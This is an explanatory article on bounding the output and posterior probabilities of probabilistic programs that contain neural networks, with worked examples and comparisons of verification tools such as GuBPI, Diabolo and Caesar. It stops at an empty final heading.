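# Automatic verification of probabilistic programs that contain neural networks

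## What does it mean to verify a probabilistic program that contains a neural network?

A probabilistic program is a computer program that draws some of its values at random. Two runs may give different results, so verifying the program means proving a statement about the probability distribution over everything it could return, for instance that the output stays below a safety limit with probability at least 0.99. Image generators and language models are probabilistic programs that contain a neural network, a function whose thousands or billions of numerical parameters are set by training on data rather than by hand. Nobody can simply read off what those parameters do, which is a large part of the reason for wanting a machine to find the proof.

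### What a probabilistic program can do

van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, take over a definition from Gordon and colleagues: an ordinary program plus two constructs, one that draws a value from a distribution and one that conditions on an observation. The rest is familiar from any programming language. The program can branch, on the toss of a coin if need be, and it can loop, possibly with no fixed limit on the number of rounds.

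Conditioning needs an example. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) uses two dice:

```
x = roll a die
y = roll a die
observe(x + y == 8)
return x
```

The simplest way to run this program is to throw the dice, test the sum, and start again whenever the test fails. Five of the 36 equally likely throws pass (2+6, 3+5, 4+4, 5+3 and 6+2), so the program returns each number from 2 to 6 with probability 1/5 and never returns 1. Statisticians call the distribution of x before the test the prior, and the distribution after it the posterior.

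Intuition can fail even for a short program once it contains a loop. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) turns a puzzle of Mossel's into a program that throws a die until it shows a 6 and keeps only the runs in which every throw was even. The kept runs average 1.5 throws, not the three we would expect if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6, because a longer run has more chances to hit an odd number and be discarded. The probability that a run lasts n throws and is kept is (1/3)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/6. These probabilities sum to 1/4, and dividing each by 1/4 gives the distribution whose average is 1.5. The paper also distinguishes two uses of the term "probabilistic programming". People who analyse randomised algorithms mean any program with random numbers, while statisticians mean a Bayesian model, where conditioning is central. The wider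 sense is more useful for neural networks, since many generators never condition on anything.

The start-again method breaks down with continuous values because an exact match almost never happens, so systems weight the runs instead. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) gives the example of a lost pedestrian who starts at a random distance of up to 3 km from home and walks random stretches of up to 1 km in either direction until reaching home. A step counter with a standard error of 0.1 km then shows 1.1 km, and the task is to infer where the walk started. One run might draw a start of 0.3 km, a stretch of 0.2 km away from home and a stretch of 0.7 km back. The total of 0.9 km is two standard deviations below the reading, so the run counts, but with a small weight. The posterior is the weighted mixture of all such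 runs, and there is no upper limit on how many stretches a run can have. When Beutner and colleagues gave this program to two standard sampling algorithms, the two histograms disagreed, and a user could not have told from them which one to believe. Beutner and colleagues then proved bounds that ruled out the histogram from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo algorithm in the Pyro system.

A verification tool can only bound the posterior that its language defines, so if that definition is wrong, even a correct proof bounds the wrong number. For example, suppose X is drawn from a standard normal distribution and we observe that X² = 4. X must then be 2 or −2, and by symmetry each has probability one half. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, shows that the density formula behind most of the major languages has a zero in the denominator here, and that an obvious repair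 assigns each value a "probability" of 2. Some systems give every run a weight of zero without warning, while others make the user add artificial noise to the observation, which changes the model. Saad proposes a new mathematical definition of conditioning but does not implement it.

### Decoders, diffusion samplers and language models

The main kinds of generative model all fit the description above. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks, and the one that makes new images, the decoder, amounts to a two-line program. The first line draws a latent variable z, a list of random numbers, from a standard normal distribution. The second passes z through the network and adds a little noise to get the image. In *Deep Probabilistic Programming*, Tran, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) wrote such a program in their language Edward, with 256 hidden neurons and images of 28 × 28 pixels. Van de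 Meent and colleagues describe the decoder as a probabilistic program that a system learns from data.

A diffusion model is a loop. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets it out, the sampler begins with an image x_L of pure noise and computes, for i = L, L−1, …, 1,

xᵢ₋₁ = (1/αᵢ) · ( xᵢ − (1 − αᵢ²)/√(1 − ᾱᵢ²) · ε(xᵢ, i) ) + σᵢ · (fresh Gaussian noise).

Here ε is the network, which estimates the noise in the current image, and αᵢ, ᾱᵢ and σᵢ are constants the designer sets in advance. The program calls the same network L times and can draw new random numbers at each call, so a proof about the final image must account for how all these numbers affect the later steps.

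A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) writes this process as a probabilistic program. At each position, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the program draws one. If the text is computer code, the program then parses and executes it, and an `observe` statement can condition on the result. *Language Model Cascades* (2022) treats entire strings from a language model, rather than single tokens, as the random values in programs with arbitrary branching and recursion. Code that calls a model several times, with ordinary code between the calls, is therefore also a probabilistic program that contains a neural network.

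Generators have one advantage over classifiers as objects of proof. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, complain that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs that a network will meet in operation, so that specifications fall back on small regions around the training examples. The latent variable of a decoder is standard normal because its designer made it so. (The prompt of a language model is another matter, and a statement about its outputs has to fix the prompt or assume a distribution for it.)

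### The question, and an example with two neurons

Write P for the distribution over outputs that the program defines. A property is a yes-or-no condition on a finished output x. Verification then comes in two forms. Someone may name a threshold η and ask whether P(x has the property) ≥ η. Or they may ask for two numbers ℓ and u, as close together as possible, with

ℓ ≤ P(x has the property) ≤ u.

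Such an interval often settles the threshold question too. The answer is yes if ℓ ≥ η and no if u < η; otherwise, answering it requires a tighter interval. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, allow formulas that combine several probabilities. In their example, a network makes hiring decisions, and the probability that it accepts a disadvantaged applicant must be at least a chosen fraction, such as 0.8, of the probability that it accepts an advantaged one.

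The following program will serve as the running example.

```
z = draw from N(0, 1)
x = ReLU(2z − 1) − ReLU(z − 2)
return x
```

N(0, 1) is the standard normal distribution. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks, and the second line of the program is a network with two such neurons. The property is x ≤ 2.

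This one is easy to settle by hand, because each neuron is either off (output zero) or on.

- If z ≤ 0.5, both neurons are off and x = 0, so the property holds.
- If 0.5 < z ≤ 2, only the first is on and x = 2z − 1. That is at most 2 exactly when z ≤ 1.5.
- If z > 2, both are on and x = (2z − 1) − (z − 2) = z + 1, which is more than 3, so the property fails.

The property therefore holds exactly when z ≤ 1.5. Since z is a standard normal variable, the true probability is 0.9332, and any method's answer can be compared with this value.

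Most work on neural network verification uses a stricter criterion. In Cordeiro and colleagues' formulation, every input that satisfies a precondition must lead to an output that satisfies a postcondition. If z can take any value, the program here fails, since z = 1.6 gives x = 2.2. That result is correct, but it doesn't show that the program behaves well 93% of the time. Normal noise is unbounded, so a sufficiently extreme z will violate many properties that people care about.

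### Why nobody does this by hand for a real network

The calculation went through the neurons' on-off patterns one by one. Two neurons allow four patterns, of which three occurred. The 256 hidden neurons in the small decoder of Tran and colleagues allow 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Most of these patterns cannot occur when the latent variable z has few coordinates, because n flat cuts divide a d-dimensional space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For a single layer of 256 neurons and a z with ten coordinates, this bound is still about 3 × 10¹⁷, and real networks have many layers and millions of neurons.

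Even the probability of a single region can be hard to compute. In the example each region was an interval, whose probability can be found from a table of the normal distribution. In ten dimensions a region is a many-sided solid, and in general there is no formula for the probability that a Gaussian variable lands in it. A shortcut is unlikely, because the problem is #P-hard even when the inputs are uniformly distributed, as Boetius and colleagues conclude from a result of Marzari and colleagues. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Boetius and colleagues note that this result concerns the worst case and does not determine which problems are solvable in practice.

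### Certain answers and likely ones

Since the exact probability cannot be computed, we judge a method by the kind of approximation it gives. A method is sound if the bounds it returns always enclose the true probability. In the running example, [0.92, 0.95] is a sound answer and [0.92, 0.93] is not. But [0, 1] is sound for every program, so soundness is of little use unless we also know how wide the interval is.

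A method is complete if it settles every question of its class, given enough time. Boetius and colleagues use the word in this sense and prove that their algorithm is complete under conditions they call mildly restrictive. Beutner and colleagues use it slightly differently, to mean that the bounds can come arbitrarily close to the true posterior. Bounds that converge to 0.9332 will eventually settle the thresholds 0.93 and 0.94, but if the threshold is exactly the true probability, the lower bound may keep rising without ever reaching it. Neither definition limits the running time, so a complete method can easily need more time than is available.

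The alternative is to sample. One can run the program 10,000 times, count the outputs with x ≤ 2, and report an interval at 99% confidence. This guarantee is statistical, and about one such interval in a hundred may miss the true probability. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound" and say that they gain efficiency by giving up certainty. In high-risk applications, they prefer the certain bounds. Much everyday sampling does not provide even a statistical guarantee. Beutner and colleagues note that a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm, which moves through the possible runs step by step, eventually approaches the right distribution, but the user does not know how long to run it.

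### What "automatic" leaves for a person to do

Every method needs a person to supply the program, the distributions of its random inputs, and the property to verify, so requiring them does not make a method less automatic. Supplying them can still take real work. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness condition for an image classifier that takes up one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the field's usual query language.

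An annotation is anything more: a hint that a person writes for the verifier and that carries part of the proof. Batz, Katoen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs*, have a good example. Their program throws M random points at a unit square and counts how many land inside a quarter circle. The claim is that the expected count is at most 0.85 × M. (The true figure is π/4 × M, or about 0.785 × M.) Since M can be any number, a verifier cannot just work through the rounds of the loop one after another. What it needs is a loop invariant, which for a claim like this is a quantity that no round raises on average. One that works is

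count + 0.85 × (number of rounds left).

Each round adds π/4 to the count on average and subtracts 0.85 from the second term, so the total falls on average. The total starts at 0.85 × M and ends equal to the count, so the expected final count is at most 0.85 × M. A machine can check this argument, but finding the formula is harder because neither it nor the number of rounds left appears in the program's text. Batz and colleagues leave finding the formula to the user, so they call their method semi-automatic.

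Someone can choose a time limit or the fineness of a grid without knowing why the claim is true, so these settings are not annotations. A bad choice makes the run longer or the bounds looser.

That leaves three grades of automation. Tools in the first grade take a program, its distributions and a property, and compute bounds without any hints. GuBPI, the tool of Beutner and colleagues, does this for recursive programs, and the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues does it for neural networks, using bounds that it computes layer by layer. In the second grade, the proof needs a hint, but a tool both finds and checks it. A bad guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, as long as the check is sound. In the third grade, a person writes the hint and the machine only checks it. *Caesar* (2026) describes a verifier of this kind, the one in which Batz and colleagues built their method. It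 turns the annotated program into logical conditions and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. Its developers list the search for invariants, by classical methods or with the help of language models, as future work.

Tools that find their own hints sometimes train a neural network to serve as the invariant or a similar certificate. This can be confused with verifying a program that contains a network, but the program being verified may be a plain loop without one. If the certificate is badly trained, it fails its check and the tool tries another. When the program contains a network, such as a decoder or a language model, verification checks that network's behaviour and is meant to detect faults from bad training.

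## How are a program's outputs and posteriors bounded automatically?

Some tools that need no hints compute the exact probability, as a formula or a fraction. Others return only lower and upper bounds on it, but they accept many programs for which no formula is known.

### Exact answers

PSI, a system by Gehr and colleagues, writes the program's distribution as a symbolic expression and simplifies it with computer algebra, solving integrals where it can. The exact answer for the running example is Φ(1.5), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. PSI handles both continuous and discrete distributions, but Beutner and colleagues point out that it may fail to find a closed form.

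*SPPL* (Saad and Rinard, 2020) restricts the language so that every program translates into a sum-product expression, a tree in which sums represent mixtures and products represent independent parts. The language allows distributions that are partly discrete and partly continuous. In the running example, x has such a distribution, because it is exactly 0 with probability 0.69 and varies continuously otherwise.

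Dice, the language of *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (2020), is for discrete distributions. It turns the program into a logical formula over coin tosses, then uses weighted model counting to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that make the formula true. For "at least one of two fair coins shows heads", three of the four combinations qualify, so the answer is 3/4. Dice uses the program's structure to split the count into smaller ones, and Beutner and colleagues credit it with exact results on programs with hundreds of thousands of random variables.

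How strongly the random variables depend on each other matters more than how many there are, and a trained network mixes all of them. Each neuron in the first layer of a decoder typically adds up weighted copies of every coordinate of the latent variable z, so the distribution of the result is no longer a product of independent parts. To use Dice, we would first have to round z to a finite number of bits, and then nearly every bit of the output would depend on nearly every bit of z. With PSI, we would run into the same obstacles as in a calculation by hand, starting with the need for a separate term for each on-off pattern of the neurons.

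None of the three systems can handle unbounded recursion either. Beutner and colleagues found programs in PSI's repository whose loops stop after a fixed number of rounds so that PSI can process them. This cutoff changes the result. In one program, the computed distribution has a spike at 10, the round at which the loop stops.

### Running a program on intervals

GuBPI replaces each random number with an interval. A run of a program depends only on the list of random numbers it draws, which Beutner and colleagues call a trace. An interval trace is a list of intervals that represents every trace whose numbers lie inside them. GuBPI runs the program on these intervals using interval arithmetic, where for example [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. It draws every random number uniformly from [0, 1] and converts it to the required distribution, so the probability of an interval trace is the product of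 its intervals' widths.

The running example draws only one number, z. Here is what we get if we cut its range into eight pieces (the cuts are arbitrary):

| z | Probability | Interval for x |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.9 | 0.8159 | [0, 0.8] |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.0484 | [0.8, 1.2] |
| 1.1 to 1.4 | 0.0549 | [1.2, 1.8] |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | 0.0260 | [1.8, 2.2] |
| 1.6 to 2 | 0.0320 | [2.2, 3] |
| 2 to 2.8 | 0.0202 | [2.2, 4.6] |
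| 2.8 to 4 | 0.0025 | [2.6, 6.2] |
| above 4 | 0.00003 | no limits |

The lower bound on P(x ≤ 2) is the total probability of the pieces whose interval lies entirely at or below 2. These are the top three rows, which add up to 0.9192. The upper bound also includes the pieces where x might be at or below 2, which are z from 1.4 to 1.6 and z above 4. This gives 0.9453. The true value, 0.9332, lies between the bounds. Finer cuts around z = 1.5 would bring them closer together.

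Some of the intervals for x are wider than they need to be. When z lies between 2 and 2.8, the neurons return values in [3, 4.6] and [0, 0.8], and subtracting these intervals gives [2.2, 4.6]. But x = z + 1 here, so x only ranges from 3 to 3.8. The computed interval is wider because interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same z. When z is above 4, both neurons are unbounded, so subtracting their intervals gives no bound on x.

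Beutner and colleagues prove that the bounds can come arbitrarily close to the true value if the program uses each random number at most once in each condition, in each weight and in the returned value. Their counterexample for programs that violate this assumption draws s and branches on whether s − s ≤ 0. If s lies in [a, b], interval arithmetic puts s − s in [a − b, b − a], which contains both positive and negative numbers however narrow [a, b] is, so the tool can never determine which branch is taken. Neural networks routinely violate the assumption because their neurons share inputs. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and the bounds in the running example still converge because the excess width shrinks as the pieces get smaller and the last piece can start further out.

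The number of pieces is a more serious problem. With 100 pieces per random number, a decoder with ten latent coordinates needs 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ interval traces.

GuBPI can avoid some of the excess width. It runs the program symbolically, follows both sides of every condition, and records the formula for x on each path. If the formulas are linear, it can split their ranges instead of the ranges of the individual random numbers, and compute volumes of many-sided solids. A ReLU network is linear on each path, so this would recover the formula x = z + 1. But each ReLU neuron written as a condition doubles the number of potential paths, so there is one potential path for every on-off pattern of the neurons.

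### Bounds after conditioning

Suppose now that we observe x ≥ 1 and want the probability of x ≤ 2 given this observation. Write A for x ≤ 2 and B for x ≥ 1. With p = P(A and B) and q = P(not A and B), the definition of conditional probability gives

P(A given B) = p / (p + q).

This fraction grows when p grows and shrinks when q grows. So if p lies in [l₁, u₁] and q lies in [l₂, u₂], then

l₁/(l₁ + u₂) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ u₁/(u₁ + l₂),

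provided that neither denominator is zero.

We can read the four numbers off the table. Only the piece from 1.1 to 1.4 certainly has x between 1 and 2, so l₁ = 0.0549. Three more pieces might (0.9 to 1.1, 1.4 to 1.6, and above 4), so u₁ = 0.1293. The pieces between 1.6 and 4 certainly have x > 2, so l₂ = 0.0548. The pieces from 1.4 to 1.6 and above 4 might too, so u₂ = 0.0808. The conditional probability therefore lies between 0.0549/0.1357 = 0.404 and 0.1293/0.1841 = 0.703. Its true value is 0.0919/0.1587 = 0.579.

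The interval is much wider than the one for P(x ≤ 2), although both come from the same table. The observation has a probability of only about 0.16, and dividing by a small number magnifies the uncertainty. Bayesian models often condition on unlikely observations, so this problem arises in practice.

The bounds also depend on how one divides. *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler rule, which divides the lower limit on P(A and B) by the upper limit on P(B), and the upper limit on P(A and B) by the lower limit on P(B). This is also sound. On our table, however, it gives [0.298, 0.954], because the calculation of the lower end includes the piece from 0.9 to 1.1 as part of B in the denominator but not in the numerator, even though every x in that piece satisfies A.

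### Weights and recursion

In the pedestrian program from the previous section, the weight of a run is the density of the step counter's reading given the distance walked. For such programs GuBPI computes two intervals for each interval trace, one for the returned value and one for the weight. To bound the total weight of runs that return a value in some set U, it adds up

- for the lower limit, probability × smallest weight, over the traces whose value certainly lies in U
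- for the upper limit, probability × largest weight, over the traces whose value might lie in U.

For the lower bound, the traces must not overlap, or the sum would count some runs twice. For the upper bound, they must cover all possible runs except a set of probability zero. Dividing as before then gives bounds on the posterior.

Covering all runs is hard when a walk can have any number of stretches. If a program doesn't weight its runs and we ignore runs with a total probability of 0.01, the upper limit rises by at most 0.01. But if the program does weight its runs, an unexplored run might have an enormous weight, so the only safe upper limit would be infinity.

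Beutner and colleagues solve this with an interval type system. A type normally records whether a value is, say, a number or text. Here, a function's type records an interval for its result and an interval for the weight it contributes. For the recursive part of the pedestrian program, the tool infers that the remaining walk has a length in [0, ∞] and that it multiplies the weight by exactly 1. The tool finds these intervals itself by treating them as unknowns, deriving constraints on them from the program text, and solving the constraints. If an interval would grow forever, the tool uses a standard technique called widening, which replaces the interval with a wider one so that the calculation ends.

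GuBPI follows the recursion to a depth that the user chooses and replaces the remaining recursion with the inferred intervals. If a pedestrian has walked 2 km by that depth and is still not home, the total distance will be at least nine standard deviations above the reading of 1.1 km. The weight is then at most about 10⁻¹⁷, so these runs hardly affect the upper bound. If the pedestrian has walked only 0.5 km by then, the interval for the total distance includes 1.1 km, and the tool has to allow for the maximum weight, about 4. Tightening the bounds requires a greater depth, which increases the number of paths.

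The soundness theorems hold for every choice of interval traces that meets the conditions above. The convergence theorem applies only to programs that meet the condition on reused numbers, terminate with probability 1, and use operations that are continuous except at the borders between boxes. For such programs and any error ε, some countable set of interval traces gives bounds within ε of the true value. A finite set is enough for the lower bound, but the upper bound may need infinitely many traces if the weights are unbounded. GuBPI needs the type system because a running tool can only process finitely many traces.

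### What GuBPI has managed

Beutner and colleagues first compared GuBPI with an earlier tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, on 18 questions about programs without weights. GuBPI took between 0.18 and 124 seconds and was usually slower, but its intervals were often much narrower. On one question the earlier tool bounded a probability by [0.4400, 3.0956], where the upper bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, and GuBPI returned [0.8682, 0.9666]. The two tools contradicted each other on three questions, and a simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI.

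PSI is the better choice when it can find the exact answer, as Beutner and colleagues themselves say. They list twelve small discrete programs on which both tools gave the same results. PSI took at most 0.14 seconds on each, and GuBPI took up to 1.92 seconds.

GuBPI is more useful for recursive programs. It took between 21 and 192 seconds on six of them, and 84 minutes on the pedestrian program. That is slow for a program of about ten lines, but generating the 10,000 misleading samples in Pyro also took about an hour. The usual statistical check for such samplers, which repeats the inference many times on simulated data, was still inconclusive after 32 hours.

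GuBPI scales badly with dimension. On a mixture of two normal distributions, it took 39 seconds in one dimension and 4 hours in two, about 370 times as long. The statistical check took 1 hour and 1.5 hours on the same two models. Even without recursion, a program with many conditions can have more paths than GuBPI can list in a reasonable time. None of the programs in the published comparisons contains a trained network, and latent variables usually have far more than two dimensions.

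### Polynomials instead of paths

Wang and colleagues object to unrolling loops because each additional round multiplies the number of paths, and any paths that remain after the last unrolled round get only a crude interval. They instead look for a single function that covers all rounds at once.

For the pedestrian, let h(pos, dist) be an upper limit on the average final weight of a run that is now at position pos and has walked dist so far. A function h is a valid limit if it meets two conditions:

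- when the walk ends, h is at least the actual weight
- before that, h is at least its own average value after one more stretch.

The function h then cannot rise on average during a run (it is a supermartingale), so its starting value is at least the average weight at the end. Reversing both inequalities gives a lower bound. The argument requires that the program terminates with probability 1 and that h stays bounded.

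The tool finds h by writing it as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. In the simplest case, h = a₁·pos + a₂·dist + a₃. The two conditions become inequalities that must hold for all values of pos and dist, and the tool uses theorems about positive polynomials to turn these into an optimisation problem for a standard solver. The solver then minimises h at a given starting point.

On its own this failed for the pedestrian example, because over an unbounded range even high-degree polynomials gave only trivial constants. Wang and colleagues therefore stop the program as soon as pos or dist exceeds 5. Any walk stopped this way would have been at least 5 km long by its end, since a pedestrian 5 km from home still has to walk back, so its final weight would be at most 2.1 × 10⁻³³⁰. They also divide the starting positions into 60 slices and compute a separate polynomial for each.

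The polynomial method, at degree 10, took 3,177 seconds on the pedestrian program, while GuBPI took 5,266 seconds on the same computer. The polynomial method's bounds were tighter for most starting points, though GuBPI's upper bounds were better for those below 0.7 km. The largest speed-up, from 648 to 42 seconds, was on a variant in which the step counter has a standard error of 5 km instead of 0.1 km. The larger error gives a broader curve, which is much easier to approximate with a polynomial, so the 15-fold speed-up is probably not typical of programs with precise observations. In four other variants, the polynomial method found useful bounds where GuBPI returned only [0, ∞].

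The method can also handle loops in which weights greater than 1 accumulate, although the total weight in such loops can be infinite. Suppose a program tosses a coin, stops on heads, and on tails triples its weight and tosses again. Each round halves the probability of still running but triples the weight, so the total weight is infinite and no posterior exists. Wang and colleagues prove that their bounds hold if the probability of a long run falls faster than the weight can grow. For a simplified model of how species multiply, with a weight of 1.1 per event, the two bounds took about 15 and 17 seconds to compute.

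The comparison also revealed an error in GuBPI. For a program with no conditioning, whose total weight must be exactly 1, it had returned an upper bound of 0.6981. Its developers have since fixed this. Wang and colleagues warn that the polynomial tool can also produce unsound bounds, because its solvers work with rounded numbers. Near 3 km, some of their upper bounds fall below zero, although a probability cannot be negative.

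Polynomials avoid the explosion of paths, but their number of coefficients can grow rapidly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 6 has 28 coefficients in two variables and 8,008 in ten. If the loop's state is an image of 28 × 28 pixels, as in a small diffusion model, the polynomial has 784 variables and about 3 × 10¹⁴ coefficients.

### Loops over whole numbers

If all variables are whole numbers, a much simpler method can bound what remains after unrolling. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, by Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, describes this method and a second, more informative one. Their tool, Diabolo, implements both without hints from the user.

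The simple method uses the probability that the loop is still running, called the residual mass. The die program from the previous section throws until it shows a 6 and discards any run with an odd number. After two throws, the program has discarded the run with probability 2/3, finished after one throw with probability 1/6, and finished after two with probability 1/18. That leaves 1/9 undecided. The method therefore bounds the probability of finishing after exactly one throw between 1/6 and 1/6 + 1/9 = 5/18. Conditions here only accept or reject a run, so weights cannot exceed 1 and the undecided runs can add at most 1/9 to the probability of any outcome.

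The paper's rule for conditioning then puts the posterior probability of one throw between 1/2 and 5/4. The probability q of keeping a run with more than one throw lies between 1/18 and 1/6. From the same numbers, the formula with p and q gives the tighter interval [1/2, 5/6]. The true value is 2/3. Both intervals shrink quickly because each further throw divides the residual mass by three, leaving less than two in a million after ten more throws. These bounds always converge if a program terminates with probability 1.

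This method cannot give an upper limit on the average number of throws. The undecided runs may be rare, but the calculation doesn't bound how long they last. GuBPI has the same limitation. The second method addresses this by bounding the whole distribution. It looks for a function ν that gives each state a non-negative number and is at least as large as the distribution at the start of the loop. One round of the loop must turn ν into at most c·ν, for some c below 1. The mass entering successive rounds is then at most ν, c·ν, c²·ν and so on, which sums to at most ν/(1 − c). The part of this sum that leaves the loop bounds the final distribution.

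Diabolo automates the search for ν by restricting it to functions that are arbitrary for small numbers and then shrink by a constant factor from each number to the next. The conditions become polynomial inequalities, which a solver can try to solve. For example, if a loop tosses a fair coin and adds 1 to X until tails comes up, then ν(n) = αⁿ gives the condition c·α ≥ 1/2. Choosing α = 0.75 and c = 2/3 shows that P(X = n) is at most 1.5 × 0.75ⁿ. The best upper bound on the average of X from such a ν is 11.09, while the true average is 1. The bound is loose, but it is finite and needs no human insight, and unrolling a few rounds first improves it considerably. For the die program, Diabolo finds tight bounds on the average number of throws, which is 1.5.

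A suitable ν exists only if the probability of long runs falls exponentially, which rules out loops whose average running time is infinite. Even when such a ν exists, the solver may not find it unless the program is small.

Diabolo's language has no continuous distributions, negative numbers, or direct support for multiplication. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights that are rarely whole numbers and often negative, so even the two-neuron example has no direct translation.

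## Can the facts needed to reason about loops be found without a human?

A program without loops has a limited number of paths, and a tool can at least try to bound each one. A loop with no fixed number of rounds can have infinitely many. GuBPI and Diabolo follow such a loop for some rounds and then put a limit on whatever is still running. Following rounds is no help with the upper bound for a loop as simple as this one:

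```
x = 5
while x < 10:
    x = x + 1 with probability 0.4, otherwise x - 1
```

After five rounds, only the run that went up every time has reached 10, so the probability that x ever reaches 10 is at least 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010. Further rounds raise this lower bound, but the upper bound stays at 1 however long we continue, because every run that has not reached 10 is still going and could in principle get there. An upper bound below 1 needs a fact that covers all rounds at once, and people end up writing this kind of fact as an annotation.

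### One function for every round

The function V(x) = 1.5ˣ is enough here. Its average value after one more round is

0.4 · 1.5ˣ⁺¹ + 0.6 · 1.5ˣ⁻¹ = 1.5ˣ · (0.6 + 0.4) = 1.5ˣ,

so V neither rises nor falls on average. It equals 1.5⁵ = 7.59 at the start and 1.5¹⁰ = 57.67 at the target. If the walk reaches the target with probability p, those runs alone contribute 57.67 · p to the average of V, and no other run can contribute a negative amount. The average cannot exceed 7.59, so p is at most 7.59/57.67 = 1.5⁻⁵ = 0.132. For this walk the bound happens to be the exact probability.

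Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, prove the general rule. Let V be a function that is never negative and that meets two conditions:

- V is at least 1 in every target state
- in every other state, the average of V after one more step is at most V.

Then V(s) is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching the target from s. In the example, dividing 1.5ˣ by 1.5¹⁰ gives such a function. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. V is at least the probability of reaching the target within zero steps, which is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere. Suppose V is at least the probability of reaching it within t steps, from every state. Outside the target, the probability for t + 1 steps is the average of the t-step probabilities over the possible next states. That is at most the average of V over those states, which is at most V at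 the current state. The bound therefore holds for every t, and so also for the probability of ever reaching the target.

Without the requirement that V is never negative, this kind of argument can lead to false conclusions. For example, V(x) = x/5 − 1 equals 1 at the target and falls on average, but it is 0 at the start, so it would "prove" that the walk never reaches 10. This happens because V is negative below 5, and the negative values cancel the contribution of the runs that reach 10.

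Reversing the inequalities doesn't give a valid lower bound either. The constant function 1 keeps the same average after each step and equals 1 at the target, so the reversed rule would wrongly imply that the walk reaches 10 with probability 1. Rules for lower bounds need more, such as a proof that the loop terminates with probability 1, but this loop does not.

### What Caesar's user writes

Finding 1.5ˣ takes some knowledge of random walks, although checking that it works takes only one line. Users of Caesar, the verifier from the first section, have to find such expressions themselves. They give Caesar the program, the claim, and a proof rule for each loop. The keyword `coproc` marks the claim as an upper bound, and `proc` marks it as a lower bound. The `pre` line gives the bound, and the `post` line gives the quantity whose expected value is bounded. If the claim is about the probability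 of an event, this quantity is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The main example in *Caesar* is a protocol that sends packets over a noisy channel and tries each one up to maxTries times. The claim is that the protocol fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − 0.01^maxTries)^packets. Because maxTries and packets remain symbolic, one proof covers all their values. With two tries per packet and 100 packets, the bound is about 1%.

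A smaller loop shows how an obvious invariant can fail. It tosses a fair coin, adds 1 to c on heads and stops on tails, and the claim is that c grows by at most 1 on average. Caesar rejects the obvious invariant, c + 1, because one toss of the running loop raises it to c + 2 on heads and leaves it at c + 1 on tails. The average is c + 1.5, which is more than c + 1. The invariant has to be c + 1 while the loop is running and c once it has stopped. The two outcomes are then c + 2 and c, which average c + 1.

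Caesar carries out this comparison for all states at once. It works backwards through the loop body to get a formula for the invariant's average after one round, then uses the solver Z3 to search for a state in which that average breaks the required inequality. Z3 may prove that there is no such state, return one as a counterexample, or stop without an answer. Some inconclusive results are unavoidable because no verifier can settle every program. But for programs and claims that use only linear arithmetic, three of Caesar's loop rules produce questions that a solver can always decide.

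The choice of rule also matters, because some rules overestimate an expected value and others underestimate it. Unrolling a loop for a few rounds underestimates the probability of reaching a target, so it can refute an upper bound but cannot prove one. On our walk, unrolling five rounds refutes the claim that this probability is at most 0.01, because it gives a lower bound of 0.4⁵ = 0.01024. Caesar lets users combine rules freely and marks unsound combinations.

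For programs with neural networks, a more basic restriction is that Caesar's language supports sampling only from discrete distributions. Users can encode a continuous distribution with the method of Batz and colleagues, which approximates its integral with sums. Caesar's developers expect heavy use of continuous distributions to cause difficulty in machine learning projects, and they plan a library to address this.

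### Better error messages

When a proof fails, a single state from Z3 is not much help, since the fault may depend on a combination of random outcomes. In *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing*, Schröer, Haase and Katoen (2025) therefore had Caesar delete statements and test whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a program builds a number from 0 to 3 using two fair coin flips, and someone claims that the number is at least 2 with probability at most 1/3. This is false because the probability is 1/2. The claim still fails after Caesar deletes the statement that sets the higher bit to 0, so that statement isn't needed to explain why, and the error message can point to the rest.

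Deletion is also useful after a successful proof. In another of their examples, a computer sends a packet over one of two routes, chosen at random. One route loses no packets and the other loses 0.05%. The claim is that at least 99% of packets arrive. Each route meets that bound on its own, so the proof still holds when the random choice is deleted, and the user has a shorter argument to read.

A proof can succeed on a faulty program if the claim is too weak to exclude the error. Schröer and colleagues plant an error in an algorithm that should pick one of n elements uniformly, by making it replace its current choice in round i with probability 1/n instead of 1/i. Caesar can still prove that the program picks each element with probability at most 1/n. But the proof also works if the loop runs only once, and Caesar can report this as a hint that the claim is too weak. For large n, the faulty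 program picks no element in about 37% of runs, which an upper bound on each element's probability doesn't exclude.

These messages tell users where their invariant or their claim is at fault. They still have to think of a better one.

### Filling in a template

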